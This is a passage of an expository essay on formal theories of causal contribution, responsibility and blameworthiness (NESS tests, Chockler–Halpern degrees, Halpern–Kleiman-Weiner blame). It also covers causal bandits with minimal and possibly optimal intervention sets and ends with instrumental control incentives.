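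Faithfulness sometimes fails because the agent's decision makes a difference. Suppose a car's speed is 50 + 10·D − 10·S, where S = 1 on a hill and D = 1 if the driver presses the accelerator harder. If the driver presses harder exactly when on a hill, the car always travels at 50, so its speed is independent of both the slope and the pedal. But without the extra pressure, the car would slow to 40 on every hill. Suppose the driver wants to travel at 50 and half the road is uphill. Never pressing harder would achieve this only half the time, and would be as good as the driver's policy only if we guaranteed a speed of 50 on hills. By Ward and colleagues' definition, the driver therefore intentionally keeps the speed at 50 on hills, even though speed and pedal are uncorrelated.

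## How are minimal sets used to divide responsibility?

Several people can bring about an outcome together even though none of them made a difference alone. Suppose three walkers find a jogger trapped under a fallen tree. It takes two people to lift the trunk, and all three lift it. If any one of them hadn't helped, the other two would still have freed the jogger, so no walker is a but-for cause of the rescue. Yet each seems to deserve some of the credit.

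### Necessary elements of sufficient sets

Braham and van Hees (2009), in *Degrees of Causation*, use this story to introduce a test that comes from law. An event c is a cause of an outcome if it is a *necessary element of a sufficient set*, or NESS for short. This means that there is a set of events for which:

- every event in the set happened, and c is one of them
- the set is sufficient for the outcome
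- the set without c is not sufficient.

Any two of the three walkers can lift the trunk, but one alone cannot. Each walker therefore belongs to two of the three minimal sufficient sets and passes the test.

The idea goes back to John Stuart Mill and is close to Mackie's INUS conditions. The legal scholars H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré stated the test in 1959, and Richard Wright developed it in the 1980s. Wright and Puppe (2016) argue in *Causation* that it should replace the but-for test, which dominates law, economics and modern philosophy. According to Fumerton and Kress (2001) in *Causation and the Law*, most scholars think Wright improved on Hart and Honoré. Wright (2021) reports in *Identifying and Assigning Liability Among Multiple Legally Responsible Causes* that academics generally accept the test, as do a growing number of the courts that know about it. Wright distinguishes causation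 from legal responsibility and liability, so passing the test does not by itself make anyone liable.

The weak version of the test, given above, requires only c to be necessary to the set, while the strong version requires every member to be necessary. Suppose a child picks up twigs while two walkers lift the trunk. The two lifts and the twigs together form a sufficient set, and each lift is necessary to it, so the weak version allows this set as evidence that the lifts were causes. The strong version does not, because the twigs are superfluous. As long as adding events never makes a sufficient set insufficient, the two versions pick out the same causes, because we can delete superfluous members from the set one at a time and c will always remain. The versions then give different results only when we count sets.

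It is also hard to say when a set is sufficient. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern 2014) discusses an example of Wright's in which Claire poisons Pamela's tea. Pamela drinks it, but David shoots her dead before the poison takes effect. David's shot caused her death and the poison did not. Yet "Claire poisoned the tea" and "Pamela drank it" together seem sufficient for her death, and "Pamela drank it" is not sufficient alone. Wright replies that the set must also include Pamela's being alive when the poison took effect, and she was not. Halpern objects that this addition doesn't make the set any more sufficient, because if Claire poisoned the tea and Pamela drank it, Pamela dies whether or not she was alive when the poison took effect.

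Beckers's distinction between grades of sufficiency helps explain why the poison didn't cause the death. Drinking the tea doesn't guarantee that the poison takes effect, because a bullet may come first, so no chain of guaranteed steps leads from the poison to the death. For the same reason, Billy's throw didn't cause the bottle to shatter. *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (Beckers, 2020) also shows that Beckers's earlier definition with Joost Vennekens amounts to Wright's test plus a condition that the cause must make a counterfactual difference.

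Conditional plans cause a similar problem. In *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, Braham and van Hees (2009) describe two assassins. The first poisons the victim in the morning. The second plans to shoot the victim in the afternoon, but only if the victim has not been poisoned, and so never fires. This plan guarantees the death whatever the first assassin does, so it passes the NESS test, even though the second assassin did nothing to the victim. Braham and van Hees conclude that the test should apply to the actions people performed, not to their conditional plans.

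### An eleven-person vote

Knowing that several people each caused an outcome does not tell us how much each contributed. Suppose eleven people choose between Mr B and Mr G by majority vote. If Mr B wins 11–0, any six of the votes guarantee his victory and no five do, so each of the 462 possible groups of six voters is a minimal sufficient set. Each voter belongs to 252 of these sets, the number of ways to choose the other five members from the remaining ten voters. If Mr B wins 6–5, his six voters form the only minimal sufficient set, and each of them is a but-for cause.

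Braham and van Hees measure a person's causal contribution by counting the sufficient sets in which that person's action is necessary, then dividing by the sum of everyone's counts. In the 11–0 vote, each voter's count is 252, so each gets 252/(11·252) = 1/11. In the 6–5 vote, each of Mr B's voters gets 1/6 and the others get nothing.

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004), count changes instead of sets. If an action is a cause by Halpern and Pearl's 2001 definition, its *degree of responsibility* is

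1/(k + 1),

where k is the smallest number of other variables we must change before the outcome depends on the action. If the action is not a cause, the degree is 0. In the 11–0 vote, five other people must switch to Mr G before any one vote decides the result, so each voter has degree 1/6. In the 6–5 vote, k = 0 and each of Mr B's voters has degree 1.

| Result | Minimal sufficient sets | Sets containing a given winning voter | Causal share | Changes needed first | Degree of responsibility |
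|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11–0 | 462 | 252 | 1/11 | 5 | 1/6 |
| 6–5 | 1 | 1 | 1/6 | 0 | 1 |

A voter belongs to far more minimal sets in the landslide, where one vote matters less, so the raw number of sets would be misleading. Dividing by the total corrects this and makes the shares add up to 1, so they show how a group divides its contribution to a single result. The degrees of responsibility are not shares of a whole, since they add up to 11/6 in the landslide and 6 in the close vote. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) points out that they allow comparisons between different situations.

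Chockler and Halpern also use the degree of responsibility to measure redundancy in a computer system. If a program has to reach a condition at least once and does so in three of its states, each state has degree 1/3, and the program would still meet the requirement if two of them failed.

### Counting sets or counting changes?

Braham and van Hees count minimal sets of votes that guarantee the result, while Chockler and Halpern use minimal sets of vote switches that would have prevented it. In a vote like this one, Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility for a voter is 1 divided by the size of the smallest such set that includes the voter's own switch. That set has six switches in the landslide and one in the close vote.

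Everyone on the winning side had the same power in those elections. In another of Braham and van Hees's examples, a committee of five adopts a proposal if one particular member, whom we'll call the chair, votes for it, or if at least three of the other four do. All five vote for it.

| Measure | Chair | Each other member |
|---|---|---|
| Share of memberships in minimal sufficient sets | 1/13 | 3/13 |
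| Share when we count every sufficient set to which the vote is necessary | 11/23 | 3/23 |
| Degree of responsibility | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Shapley value | 3/5 | 1/10 |

The minimal sufficient sets are the chair alone and the four possible trios of other members. The chair belongs to one of them and each other member belongs to three, which produces the first row. Braham and van Hees reject this result because the chair can bring about the outcome alone, while the others can do so only in threes. They use the weak NESS test, which also counts sets with superfluous members. The chair's vote is necessary for the sufficiency of any set that contains it and at most two other votes, and there are 1 + 4 + 6 = 11 such sets. Minimal sets therefore identify the right causes here but give the wrong shares of responsibility.

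Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility doesn't distinguish the chair from the others either. Defeating the proposal would have required the chair and any two other members to switch, so everyone belongs to a smallest preventing set of three. The chair belongs to all six of these sets and each other member to three, but the degree depends only on the size of the sets. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* makes this objection with three players whose preventing sets are {1, 3} and {2, 3}, the same pattern as the switches that darken the lamp. All three players have degree ½, although player 3 belongs to both sets.

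That paper proposes the *Shapley value*, a standard way to divide a total in game theory. Each person's share is the probability that their arrival makes a coalition successful when people join in random order. The chair's arrival does so if at most two others have already joined, which happens in three fifths of the orders. Braham and van Hees rejected this value because one of its axioms concerns combining two games, and they see no reason why causal contributions in the combined game should follow from those in the separate ones.

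Every row of the table also depends on what we count as one action. Suppose one litre of a toxin kills all the fish in a river. Firm 1 dumps 2 litres and firm 2 dumps half a litre. If each firm performs a single action, firm 1's action is sufficient alone and firm 2's is never necessary, so firm 2 is not a cause. Braham and van Hees divide the toxin into half-litre units instead. Any two of the five units are enough to kill the fish, so each unit gets a share of 1/5. Firm 1 then has 4/5 of the causal contribution and firm 2 has 1/5.

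Halpern finds the same sensitivity in an election where one voter controls 8 votes and another controls 3, and both support Mr B. If neither can split their votes, only the first voter is a cause. If they can, the first has degree 1 and the second has degree ½, because the second would decide the result if the first split 4–4. The second voter's degree would still be ½ if they had one vote and the first voter had 1,000, which seems too high. Halpern considers weighting the variables, or counting how many of the possible changes make a voter decisive. The first voter could divide the 8 votes in eight other ways, and three of these make the second voter decisive, so counting would lower the second voter's degree to 3/8. Halpern also mentions replacing 1/(k + 1) with 1/2ᵏ, so that responsibility falls faster as the number of changes, k, grows.

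Some philosophers doubt that any such number measures something real. In *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute*, Baron, Beebee and colleagues (2025) examine whether causal contribution comes in degrees, and name Braham and van Hees among those who think it does. If this five-author paper could not have existed without all five, Braham and van Hees's simpler measure would give each author one fifth of the contribution, even if one wrote most of it. The shares would be different if the work were divided into pages, and different again if it were divided into ideas.

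### Blame and what the agent knew

Ten marksmen fire at a prisoner. One rifle holds a live bullet, and nobody knows which. The marksman who fires it has degree of responsibility 1 for the death, and the other nine have degree 0. But all ten knew and did the same things, so it seems wrong to blame only one. Chockler and Halpern define the *degree of blame* as the expected degree of responsibility, using the probabilities that the agent gives to the possible settings and models before acting. Each marksman then has degree of blame 1/10.

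Suzy's throw gives a more complicated expectation. Before throwing, she thinks four situations are equally likely:

- Billy has already broken the bottle, so her degree of responsibility is 0.
- Their rocks will hit together, so it is ½.
- Her rock will hit before Billy's, so it is 1.
- Billy will not throw, so it is 1.

Her degree of blame is the average of her four degrees of responsibility, (0 + ½ + 1 + 1)/4 = 5/8. The third is 1 because we may hold fixed that Billy's rock does not hit. If we don't allow his accurate throw to miss, both that degree and her blame drop to ½.

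Blame and responsibility can differ completely. A marksman who is certain that his rifle holds a blank has degree of blame 0, even if he fires the live bullet. Always using people's actual beliefs would therefore excuse careless people. Chockler and Halpern describe a doctor who gives a patient a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. The patient has high blood pressure and dies. The doctor's degree of blame is 0 given the doctor's own beliefs, but high given the beliefs of a doctor who had read the literature and checked the patient's blood pressure. The definition works with either set of beliefs, so a court still has to decide which to use.

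### A reasonable way to avoid being a cause

Braham and van Hees acknowledge that degrees of causation are not degrees of moral responsibility. In one of their examples, a junior officer orders soldiers to execute a prisoner of war. A senior officer stays silent, though the soldiers would have obeyed the senior officer instead. The order and the silence are both necessary to the only sufficient set, so each officer has half of the causal contribution. But the senior officer had the authority to stop the execution and seems more responsible.

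*An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* adds two requirements to the NESS test. A person is morally responsible for an outcome if their action was a cause of it, they chose autonomously, and they had a reasonable opportunity to do otherwise. The paper defines an action's *avoidance potential* as the number of combinations of choices other people might rationally make under which a person who takes that action would not be a cause of the outcome. The person had a reasonable opportunity to do otherwise if some *eligible* alternative, meaning one we could reasonably demand, had a higher avoidance potential than the action they took.

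Suppose two snipers shoot a victim at the same moment, and either shot would have been fatal. Sniper 2 was going to shoot regardless, so sniper 1 could not have saved the victim. But sniper 1 could have avoided being a cause of the death by not shooting. Shooting has an avoidance potential of 0 and not shooting has an avoidance potential of 1, so sniper 1 is responsible. Responsibility depends on whether the agent could have stayed out of every relevant sufficient set, rather than on whether the agent could have changed the outcome.

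Eligibility allows for excuses. A driver who hands his car to an armed hijacker contributes to the bank robbery the hijacker then commits with it. But he could have refused only by risking his life, which nobody could reasonably demand. Braham and van Hees do not offer a theory of what is reasonable, though their definition shows where one would be needed.

One application of the definition is the tragedy of the commons, in which herders ruin a shared pasture because each gains by grazing more animals. Since all the herders together ruin the pasture, we can remove them one at a time until we reach a minimal group whose grazing is still enough to ruin it. Every member of that group is a cause by the NESS test. A member is responsible if he could have grazed fewer animals without hardship and would then not have been a cause, but a herder whose family would have starved is not responsible.

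### Degree of blameworthiness

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner ask instead how much an action raised the probability of the outcome, and what it would have cost to act differently. For an action a, an alternative a′ and a bad outcome φ, let

δ(a, a′) = max(0, P(φ if a) − P(φ if a′)).

Let c(a) be the expected cost of a, such as effort, danger or distress, measured in utility. Choose a number N greater than the cost of any available action. The blameworthiness of a relative to a′ is

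δ(a, a′) · (N − max(c(a′) − c(a), 0))/N,

and the *degree of blameworthiness* of a is the largest value of this expression for any alternative a′.

Suppose Bob could save Tom only by giving up his own life, and does nothing. His inaction raises the probability of Tom's death from 0 to 1, so δ = 1. If dying has a cost of 90 and N is 100, Bob's blameworthiness is (100 − 90)/100 = 0.1. If N is 1,000, it is 0.91. The result depends heavily on N, which determines how much weight cost gets. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner expect N to differ between situations, but give no rule for choosing it.

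Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of blameworthiness applies to one outcome at a time. Suppose six people will die if an agent does nothing. If he pulls a lever, five will still die, but the sixth person's probability of dying falls to 0.2. If he doesn't pull it, his blameworthiness is 0 for the five deaths and 0.8 for the sixth, assuming that pulling the lever has no drawbacks. Under this definition, an agent who diverts a trolley from five people to one is fully blameworthy for that one death, even though most people approve of the choice. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner concede that others might call him "responsible" rather than "blameworthy". They treat intention as a separate component of moral responsibility and leave open how to combine the two.

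### When everyone expects the others to do harm

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition gives an uncomfortable answer when a group does harm. They consider fishermen whose stocks will collapse if more than a couple of them overfish. Suppose there are ten fishermen, three are enough to cause a collapse, and all ten overfish. One fisherman's choice affects whether the stocks collapse only if exactly two of the other nine overfish. If he thinks each of the others will overfish independently with probability p, his blameworthiness, ignoring costs, is 36·p²·(1 − p)⁷.

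| Probability that each other fisherman overfishes | Blameworthiness of one fisherman |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.07 |
| 0.9 | 0.000003 |

If ten fishermen shared the blame equally, each would have 1/10. A fisherman who expects the worst of his colleagues has much less, and one who trusts them has more, although both do the same thing. If all ten justifiably expect the worst, they destroy the fishery, but each has little blame.

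Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner call this result "somewhat disconcerting". The group, considered as a single agent, has a blameworthiness close to 1, because together the fishermen could have prevented the collapse. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that Chockler and Halpern's degrees of responsibility could help divide this blame among the members. Seven others would have to hold back before one fisherman's choice mattered, so each fisherman has degree 1/8. Braham and van Hees's causal measure gives each 1/10. Neither figure depends on what the fishermen expected of each other.

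The disagreement is clearest in the case of the two snipers. If each knows that the other will shoot, neither shot changes the probability of death, so both snipers have a blameworthiness of 0. Braham and van Hees hold both responsible. Their answer is easier to accept, since otherwise each murderer could escape responsibility because the other also fired.

### Frankfurt's case

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt described a person who seems responsible for something that would have happened anyway. In Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's version, Black wants Jones to kill Smith. Jones poisons Smith on his own initiative, but if he had not, Black would have persuaded him to shoot Smith. The poisoning is an actual cause of the death because Smith would survive if Jones did not use the poison and we held fixed that Black did not intervene.

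Jones's blameworthiness depends on how likely Black was to bring about Smith's death if Jones had not poisoned him. If that probability is q, Jones's blameworthiness is 1 − q. If Black was certain to succeed, Jones's blameworthiness is 0, even though he intended to kill Smith and did. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find this reasonable and argue that such certainty is unrealistic. They compare Jones to someone who votes for a candidate whom the army would have installed anyway. The voter still bears some blame for the result because the army might have failed.

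Jones's degree of blame also depends on whose probabilities we use. In many versions of the story, Jones doesn't know that Black exists. Jones then reasonably believes that Smith would live without the poison, and is fully blameworthy given that belief. So the verdict of 0 is a problem only if Jones had good reason to be sure that Black would succeed. It is still a problem in that case, because knowing that someone else will arrange a murder seems a poor excuse for committing it.

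Sniper 1 could have avoided being a cause by doing nothing, but if Jones does nothing, Black persuades him to shoot and he becomes a cause in another way. Under the 2009 version of Braham and van Hees's definition, Jones's responsibility depends on whose action we take the shooting to be. If it is Jones's, he has no alternative with a higher avoidance potential and is not responsible. If it is Black's, Jones is responsible for the poisoning.

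### Must a responsible person have been able to prevent the outcome?

The political theorist Peter Morriss held that people are blameless for an outcome they had no power to prevent. Braham and van Hees disagree, citing a case in which two firms pollute a river. Firm 1 dumps two toxins. The first is enough to kill the fish on its own, and the second would kill them only in combination with the toxin that firm 2 dumps. Firm 2 could neither kill the fish by itself nor save them, but its toxin belongs to a sufficient set, and excusing the firm entirely seems wrong.

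Membership in a sufficient set may also be too strict a requirement. Suppose five voters have 35, 20, 15, 15 and 15 votes, and a harmful proposal needs 51 to pass. Only the first three voters support it. The first two have 55 votes between them, and the third cannot replace either, so the third voter's support is not necessary to any sufficient set. If the fourth voter had also supported the proposal, the third would have been a cause, because 35 + 15 + 15 = 65 is enough and 35 + 15 = 50 is not. In *Degrees of Causation*, Braham and van Hees suggest that the third voter may be blameworthy anyway, since only luck kept that vote from contributing. In *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, however, they require a causal contribution. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, the third voter can be blameworthy, because the definition depends only on what the voter could expect beforehand.

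### Can a group be responsible when no member is?

The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a group can bear responsibility that its members do not. His example is a committee of three workers deciding whether to give up some pay for a safety device. They vote on three questions, and the pay cut goes ahead if a majority answers yes to each one.

| Question | Worker A | Worker B | Worker C | Majority |
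|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the danger serious? | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Is the device effective? | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Is the loss bearable? | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Is the pay cut justified overall? (not put to a vote) | no | no | no | |

Each answer wins by two votes to one, so the committee adopts a pay cut that every member opposes. Pettit concludes that the workers' families can blame only the committee as a whole.

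Every yes vote was decisive, so each worker was a but-for cause of the pay cut and could have stopped it by changing one answer. Braham and van Hees therefore focus on whether it would have been reasonable to demand this. If the workers should answer each question honestly, none had an eligible alternative, and Pettit is right. If they may vote strategically, all three are responsible, because each could have avoided contributing by voting no on everything. Braham and van Hees think strategic voting is harder to justify when a committee of experts is judging facts than when people are voting on their own interests. This is a persuasive reply to Pettit, who assumes that the workers vote as they judge but doesn't argue that they must.

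### Do the measures match people's judgments?

Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, says that experiments qualitatively support the degree of responsibility. Halpern cites a 2010 study by Gerstenberg and Lagnado as evidence that people use something like it. But a 2012 study by Zultan, Gerstenberg and Lagnado suggests that people also consider how many ways a person's action could become decisive, which would favour measures that count sets. In the committee of five, for example, the chair's vote can become decisive in more ways than anyone else's, although the smallest number of changes needed to make a vote decisive is the same for everyone.

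People may be judging more than one quantity. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner cite a finding by Cushman (2008) that judgments of how wrong an action was depend mostly on what the agent believed and wanted, while judgments of punishment also depend on what the action caused. Blameworthiness in their sense fits judgments of wrongness, because one can calculate it before anyone acts. They expect autonomous AI systems to use it mainly when choosing what to do. The degree of responsibility fits judgments of punishment better, because it depends on what actually happened.

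## How do minimal sets show what can be controlled?

Someone who wants to improve an outcome has to choose which variables to act on. Acting on all of them does not always give the most control, because forcing a variable to a value cuts it off from its causes, and those causes may have been improving the outcome.

Suppose Ada sends Ben a one-bit message Z. Her machine scrambles it with a secret key U, and his machine unscrambles it with the same key. The signal on the line, X, is 1 if exactly one of Z and U is 1. Ben's reading, Y, is 1 if exactly one of X and U is 1. The message and the key are each 1 with probability one half. The graph is Z → X → Y, and the key is also a common cause of X and Y. The equations come from *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (Park and Lee, 2026), which uses them without the story. We want Ben to read 1, but we cannot see the key.

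| What we set | Number of interventions | Probability that Ben reads 1 |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1 | ½ |
| the message | 2 | 1 if we send 1, 0 if we send 0 |
| the signal | 2 | ½ either way |
| both | 4 | ½ in every case |

Sending the message 1 always works, because the two machines cancel the key. If we also force the signal, it no longer contains the key, so Ben's machine scrambles it instead of unscrambling it.

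### Redundant interventions

*Structural Causal Bandits* (Lee and Bareinboim, 2018) defines a *minimal intervention set* as a set of variables for which no proper subset, held at the same values, gives the same expected outcome in every model on the graph. The variables outside the subset follow their equations. Setting both the message and the signal always has the same effect on Ben's reading as setting the signal alone, so {Z, X} is not minimal. Excluding it reduces the number of interventions from nine to five.

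Their criterion is that every member must have a directed path to the outcome that avoids all the other members. As we saw earlier, a member without such a path has no influence once we hold the others fixed. If a member does have such a path, at least one model needs that member. For example, let every variable equal the sum of its direct causes plus a coin flip. Forcing the member to one more than the average value it would otherwise have then raises the expected outcome, because none of the variables we hold fixed are on the path.

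A minimal intervention set is minimal among the sets that have the same effect, whereas a subset-minimal set is minimal among the sets that meet one shared condition. So the empty set, {Z} and {X} are all minimal intervention sets, even though the empty set is a proper subset of the other two. If an outcome has r direct causes and no other variables affect it, all 2ʳ subsets of those causes are minimal intervention sets. A minimal intervention set also doesn't have to fix the outcome. For example, Ben's reading still depends on the key when the signal is held at 1.

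### Interventions that can never be best

One of the five remaining interventions, doing nothing, can never do better than the best choice of message. Ada's message shares no hidden cause with Ben's reading, so the average result for a given message is the same whether she happens to send it or we make her send it. Doing nothing therefore yields an average of the results for the two messages, which cannot exceed the larger of them. This leaves four interventions. Lee and Bareinboim report the same counts of 9, 5 and 4 for this graph.

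Which minimal intervention set is best depends on the equations. In Ada's case, setting the message is best. But if the outcome were X + U, forcing the signal to 1 would yield 1.5 on average, while either message would yield 1. Lee and Bareinboim call a minimal intervention set *possibly optimal* if, in at least one model on the graph, its best intervention is strictly better than the best intervention on any other minimal intervention set. Here {Z} and {X} are both possibly optimal.

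Sometimes it is best not to intervene. Suppose a nurse notices something about each patient that the records omit, and uses it to choose which of two drugs to order (Z). The patient gets that drug (X) and recovers (Y) if it suits them. If half the patients need one drug and half need the other, and the nurse always orders the right one, everyone recovers. Giving everyone the same drug would cure only half. The graph is again Z → X → Y, but the hidden cause, which is what the nurse notices, now affects Z and Y.

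| Hidden common causes in Z → X → Y | Possibly optimal sets | Interventions worth trying |
|---|---|---|
| none | {X} | 2 |
| of Z and Y | ∅, {X} | 3 |
| of X and Y | {Z}, {X} | 4 |
| of Z and Y, and of X and Y | ∅, {Z}, {X} | 5 |

When the outcome shares no hidden cause with any variable upstream of it, its direct causes form the only possibly optimal set. In general, Lee and Bareinboim's test of a set is as follows:

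1. Delete all arrows into its members, including those from hidden causes, and keep only the variables that still have a path to the outcome.
2. Starting with the outcome, collect every variable that shares a hidden cause with one already collected, and everything downstream of those variables. Repeat until nothing new appears.
3. Find the *border*, the variables outside this collection that have an arrow into it. The set is possibly optimal exactly when it equals the border.

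For Ada and Ben, if we set nothing, the collection is {Y, X} and the border is {Z}, so the empty set fails. Setting Z leaves the border at {Z}, so {Z} passes. Setting X cuts its link to the key, so the collection is only {Y}, the border is {X}, and {X} also passes.

The test works because hidden causes inside the collection may coordinate its variables in a useful way, as the nurse's knowledge does, and intervening on those variables can destroy that coordination. No hidden cause links the border variables to the collection, so setting them to their best values doesn't destroy any useful coordination.

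### Learning which intervention is best

The graph rules out some options, and experiments have to determine which of the remaining ones is best. A standard model of this problem is the *multi-armed bandit*, in which a player repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average rewards, like the arms of several slot machines. The player's *regret* is the total expected reward lost by not choosing the best option every time. Lee and Bareinboim simulated the problem 300 times for each of several causal models. The table gives the average regret under Thompson sampling, a common learning method, for a model on Ada and Ben's graph and for one with six variables.

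| Interventions the learner may try | Number, 3 variables | Regret after 1,000 rounds | Number, 6 variables | Regret after 10,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on possibly optimal sets | 4 | 16.1 | 16 | 91.4 |
| on minimal intervention sets | 5 | 21.4 | 75 | 472.4 |
| all | 9 | 42.9 | 243 | 1,469.0 |
| only those that set every variable | 4 | 272.1 | 32 | 2,784.8 |

In the three-variable model, the first and last rows both allow four interventions, yet regret differs by a factor of about 17. The gain there therefore comes from which interventions are available, not how many. A learner who always sets every variable cannot choose the best intervention in either model, however long it experiments. In a third model, with no hidden common causes, setting every variable did find the best result because it includes setting the direct causes, but it took longer. With another learning method,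 regret after 1,000 rounds was 12, compared with 3 for the possibly optimal set.

These simulations gave the learner the correct graph, so they measure what the graph is worth to someone who has it.

### Variables that nobody can set

Often we can't set some of the variables directly. *Structural Causal Bandits with Non-manipulable Variables* (Lee and Bareinboim, 2018) gives the example of diet, which affects cholesterol, which affects heart failure. A hidden factor influences both diet and heart failure. This graph has the same structure as the nurse's, so if we could set both diet and cholesterol, only doing nothing and setting cholesterol could be best. But nobody can set cholesterol directly. If we simply removed that option, only doing nothing would remain, and we would never try changing the patient's diet.

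Diet was excluded only because controlling cholesterol was at least as good. If we can't control cholesterol, controlling diet can be the best option. Park and Lee give a model on this graph in which the expected outcome, where higher is better, is 0.4375 if we do nothing, at most 0.525 if we set the first variable, and at most 0.55 if we set the second. Setting the first variable is therefore best when we can't set the second.

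Lee and Bareinboim solve this by removing the unavailable variables from the graph before applying the test. Each path that ran through a removed variable becomes a direct arrow, and the hidden causes that acted through it become hidden causes of the variables it affected. Diet then points directly to heart failure and shares a hidden cause with it, and the possibly optimal sets are ∅ and {diet}. For minimal intervention sets, it is enough to cross off the sets that contain unavailable variables. Good places to act depend on which decisions are available, as causes do for Heckerman and Shachter.

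An unavailable intervention can still show the limits of the available ones, because removing a restriction can never make the best result worse. In another of Park and Lee's examples, two variables cannot be controlled in the setting of interest, but data from elsewhere show that someone who could set every variable would get at most 0.7697. This lowers the upper limit for one available action to 0.7697, from the 0.8066 allowed by the data on that action.

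### Interventions that respond to observations

Suppose the nurse always orders the wrong drug. If we do nothing, nobody recovers, and if we give everyone the same drug, half do. But if we give each patient the drug the nurse did not order, everyone recovers. This is a *conditional intervention*, which replaces a variable's equation with a rule that uses observed values, just as a policy sets a decision based on observed values. We never change the nurse's order, but we use it to tell which drug the patient needs. So for conditional interventions, we need to know which variables to observe as well as which to change.

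*The Minimal Search Space for Conditional Causal Bandits* (Simoes and colleagues, 2025) gives a graphical description of the smallest set of variables guaranteed to contain the best place for a conditional intervention. The variables in this set are alternative places to intervene, unlike those in a minimal intervention set, which must all be intervened on together.

If we can control only one variable, the best choice may not be a direct cause of the outcome. Suppose a tank fills only if two pumps both run, and one breaker, now off, supplies both. Switching on the breaker starts both pumps, while forcing one pump to run leaves the other idle, so we need to consider the breaker as well as the pumps. If there are no hidden causes, we don't need to consider a power station that affects the tank only through the breaker, because controlling the breaker directly is at least as good.

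### Partly known graphs

Observational data often fit several graphs. Suppose A, Y and B are all correlated, but A and B are independent once we know Y. Then A may affect Y or B may affect Y, but not both, because two separate causes of Y would become dependent once we knew Y.

By the definition above, {A, B} is still a minimal intervention set, because A affects Y in one model and B affects Y in another, so we cannot always drop either variable. But there is no single model in which both are needed. Park, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Causal Bandits under Markov Equivalence*, therefore define a stricter concept, the *definitely minimal intervention set*, for which a single model must rule out every proper subset, so {A, B} does not qualify.

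They also proposed a graphical test for such sets, which Park and Lee have since shown to be wrong. In the counterexample, X might affect the outcome through A, and Z might affect it through B. Either route is possible alone, but if both existed, fitting the data would also require arrows from A to Z and from B to X. These would create the loop X → A → Z → B → X, so no permitted graph needs both X and Z, yet the pair {X, Z} passes the published test. Park and Lee have no direct graphical test to replace it, so they search through the ways of orienting the uncertain arrows.

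They choose which interventions to try by collecting every set that is possibly optimal in at least one of the graphs that fit the data. Whichever graph is correct, this collection contains a best intervention. A stricter rule, requiring a set to do better than every other set from all the graphs, would exclude doing nothing in the example of A, Y and B. In every permitted graph, at least one of A and B has no effect on Y, so acting on that variable ties with doing nothing.

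Park and Lee also replaced the earlier experiments. They simulated six models for 50,000 rounds, 100 times each, with two learning methods. Their collection had the lowest average regret in all twelve comparisons. In one model, it reduced the number of interventions from 19,683 to 54, and regret under Thompson sampling fell from about 4,930 to 31.

But a shorter list does not always help. In another model, keeping only the definitely minimal sets reduced 2,187 interventions to 627, yet one learning method did slightly worse, with a regret of 4,375 instead of 4,195, possibly because redundant interventions include copies of the best one, which makes it easier to find by chance. Lee and Bareinboim had noticed this early in one of their simulations, where 9 of the 81 interventions were optimal but only 1 of the 49 on minimal intervention sets was.

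### Giving two variables different versions of a cause

An ordinary intervention on a variable changes what all its effects receive. In *Counterfactual Structural Causal Bandits*, Park and Lee (2026) describe a hospital where a physician and an AI tool both receive a patient's description of their health, and both assessments affect the treatment. The hospital could show the physician the patient's own words and give the tool a standardised version. Park and Lee call this a *counterfactual* action, because the tool responds as it would have if the patient had described their health differently.

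Suppose the physician judges well only from the patient's own words, the tool works well only with the standardised version, and the treatment succeeds only if both do well. Then giving both the same description never leads to success, but giving the physician the patient's own words and the tool the standardised version does. Since the agent can still choose ordinary interventions, adding split ones never makes its best option worse.

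Some splits are impossible. If the physician also reads the tool's score, the physician cannot respond to the score for one description while the treatment depends on the score for another, because the tool would have to produce two scores for the same patient. Park and Lee therefore allow only actions that someone could carry out.

Minimality also removes less redundancy among counterfactual actions than among ordinary interventions. Suppose the physician's assessment affects the outcome only through a written recommendation. Passing the patient's own words to the assessment then always has the same result as setting the recommendation to what those words would have produced, although neither action contains an unnecessary part. Ordinary minimal intervention sets never duplicate each other in this way. Because counterfactual actions can, a search over them has to keep one representative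 of each group of equivalent actions. Park and Lee's later paper also revises the graphical criteria for these actions.

### What does an agent have reason to control?

An AI system that is part of a model can influence other variables only through its own decision. Its designers may want to know which ones it has reason to influence. Everitt and colleagues answer with the *instrumental control incentive*. Suppose the agent follows an optimal policy, and let U_{X_d} be the utility it would get if X alone took the value it would have had under another decision d. The agent has an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy, some d gives

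E[U_{X_d}] ≠ E[U],

where both expectations take account of what the agent has observed. In other words, the agent would care about its influence on X if it could choose that influence separately from its other effects.

We return to the version of the garage story in which Bob regrets losing Alice's car and enjoys the warmth of the fire. His utility is 10·I − 2·C + 0.5·W − D, and burning the garage is worth 7.5. We now add smoke that drifts over the next village and that Bob does not care about.

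| Variable given its value without the fire | Bob's utility if he burns the garage | Instrumental control incentive? | Does Bob intend it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| payment | −2.5 | yes | yes |
| car | 9.5 | yes | no |
| warmth | 7 | yes | no |
| smoke | 7.5 | no | no |

The incentive to control a variable covers more effects than intention does, because any change in utility counts, however small and in either direction, while an intended effect has to belong to a minimal set. Bob has an incentive to control what happens to the car, since he would spare it if he could, but he does not burn the garage to destroy it.

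A person can also intend an outcome without having an instrumental control incentive on it. Nora's flag stayed down whether or not she ordered her book, so giving it the value it would have had without the order changes nothing, and she has no such incentive on it. Yet the flag belongs to a minimal set with the parcel. The incentive test changes one variable at a time, so it cannot detect variables that matter only in combination.

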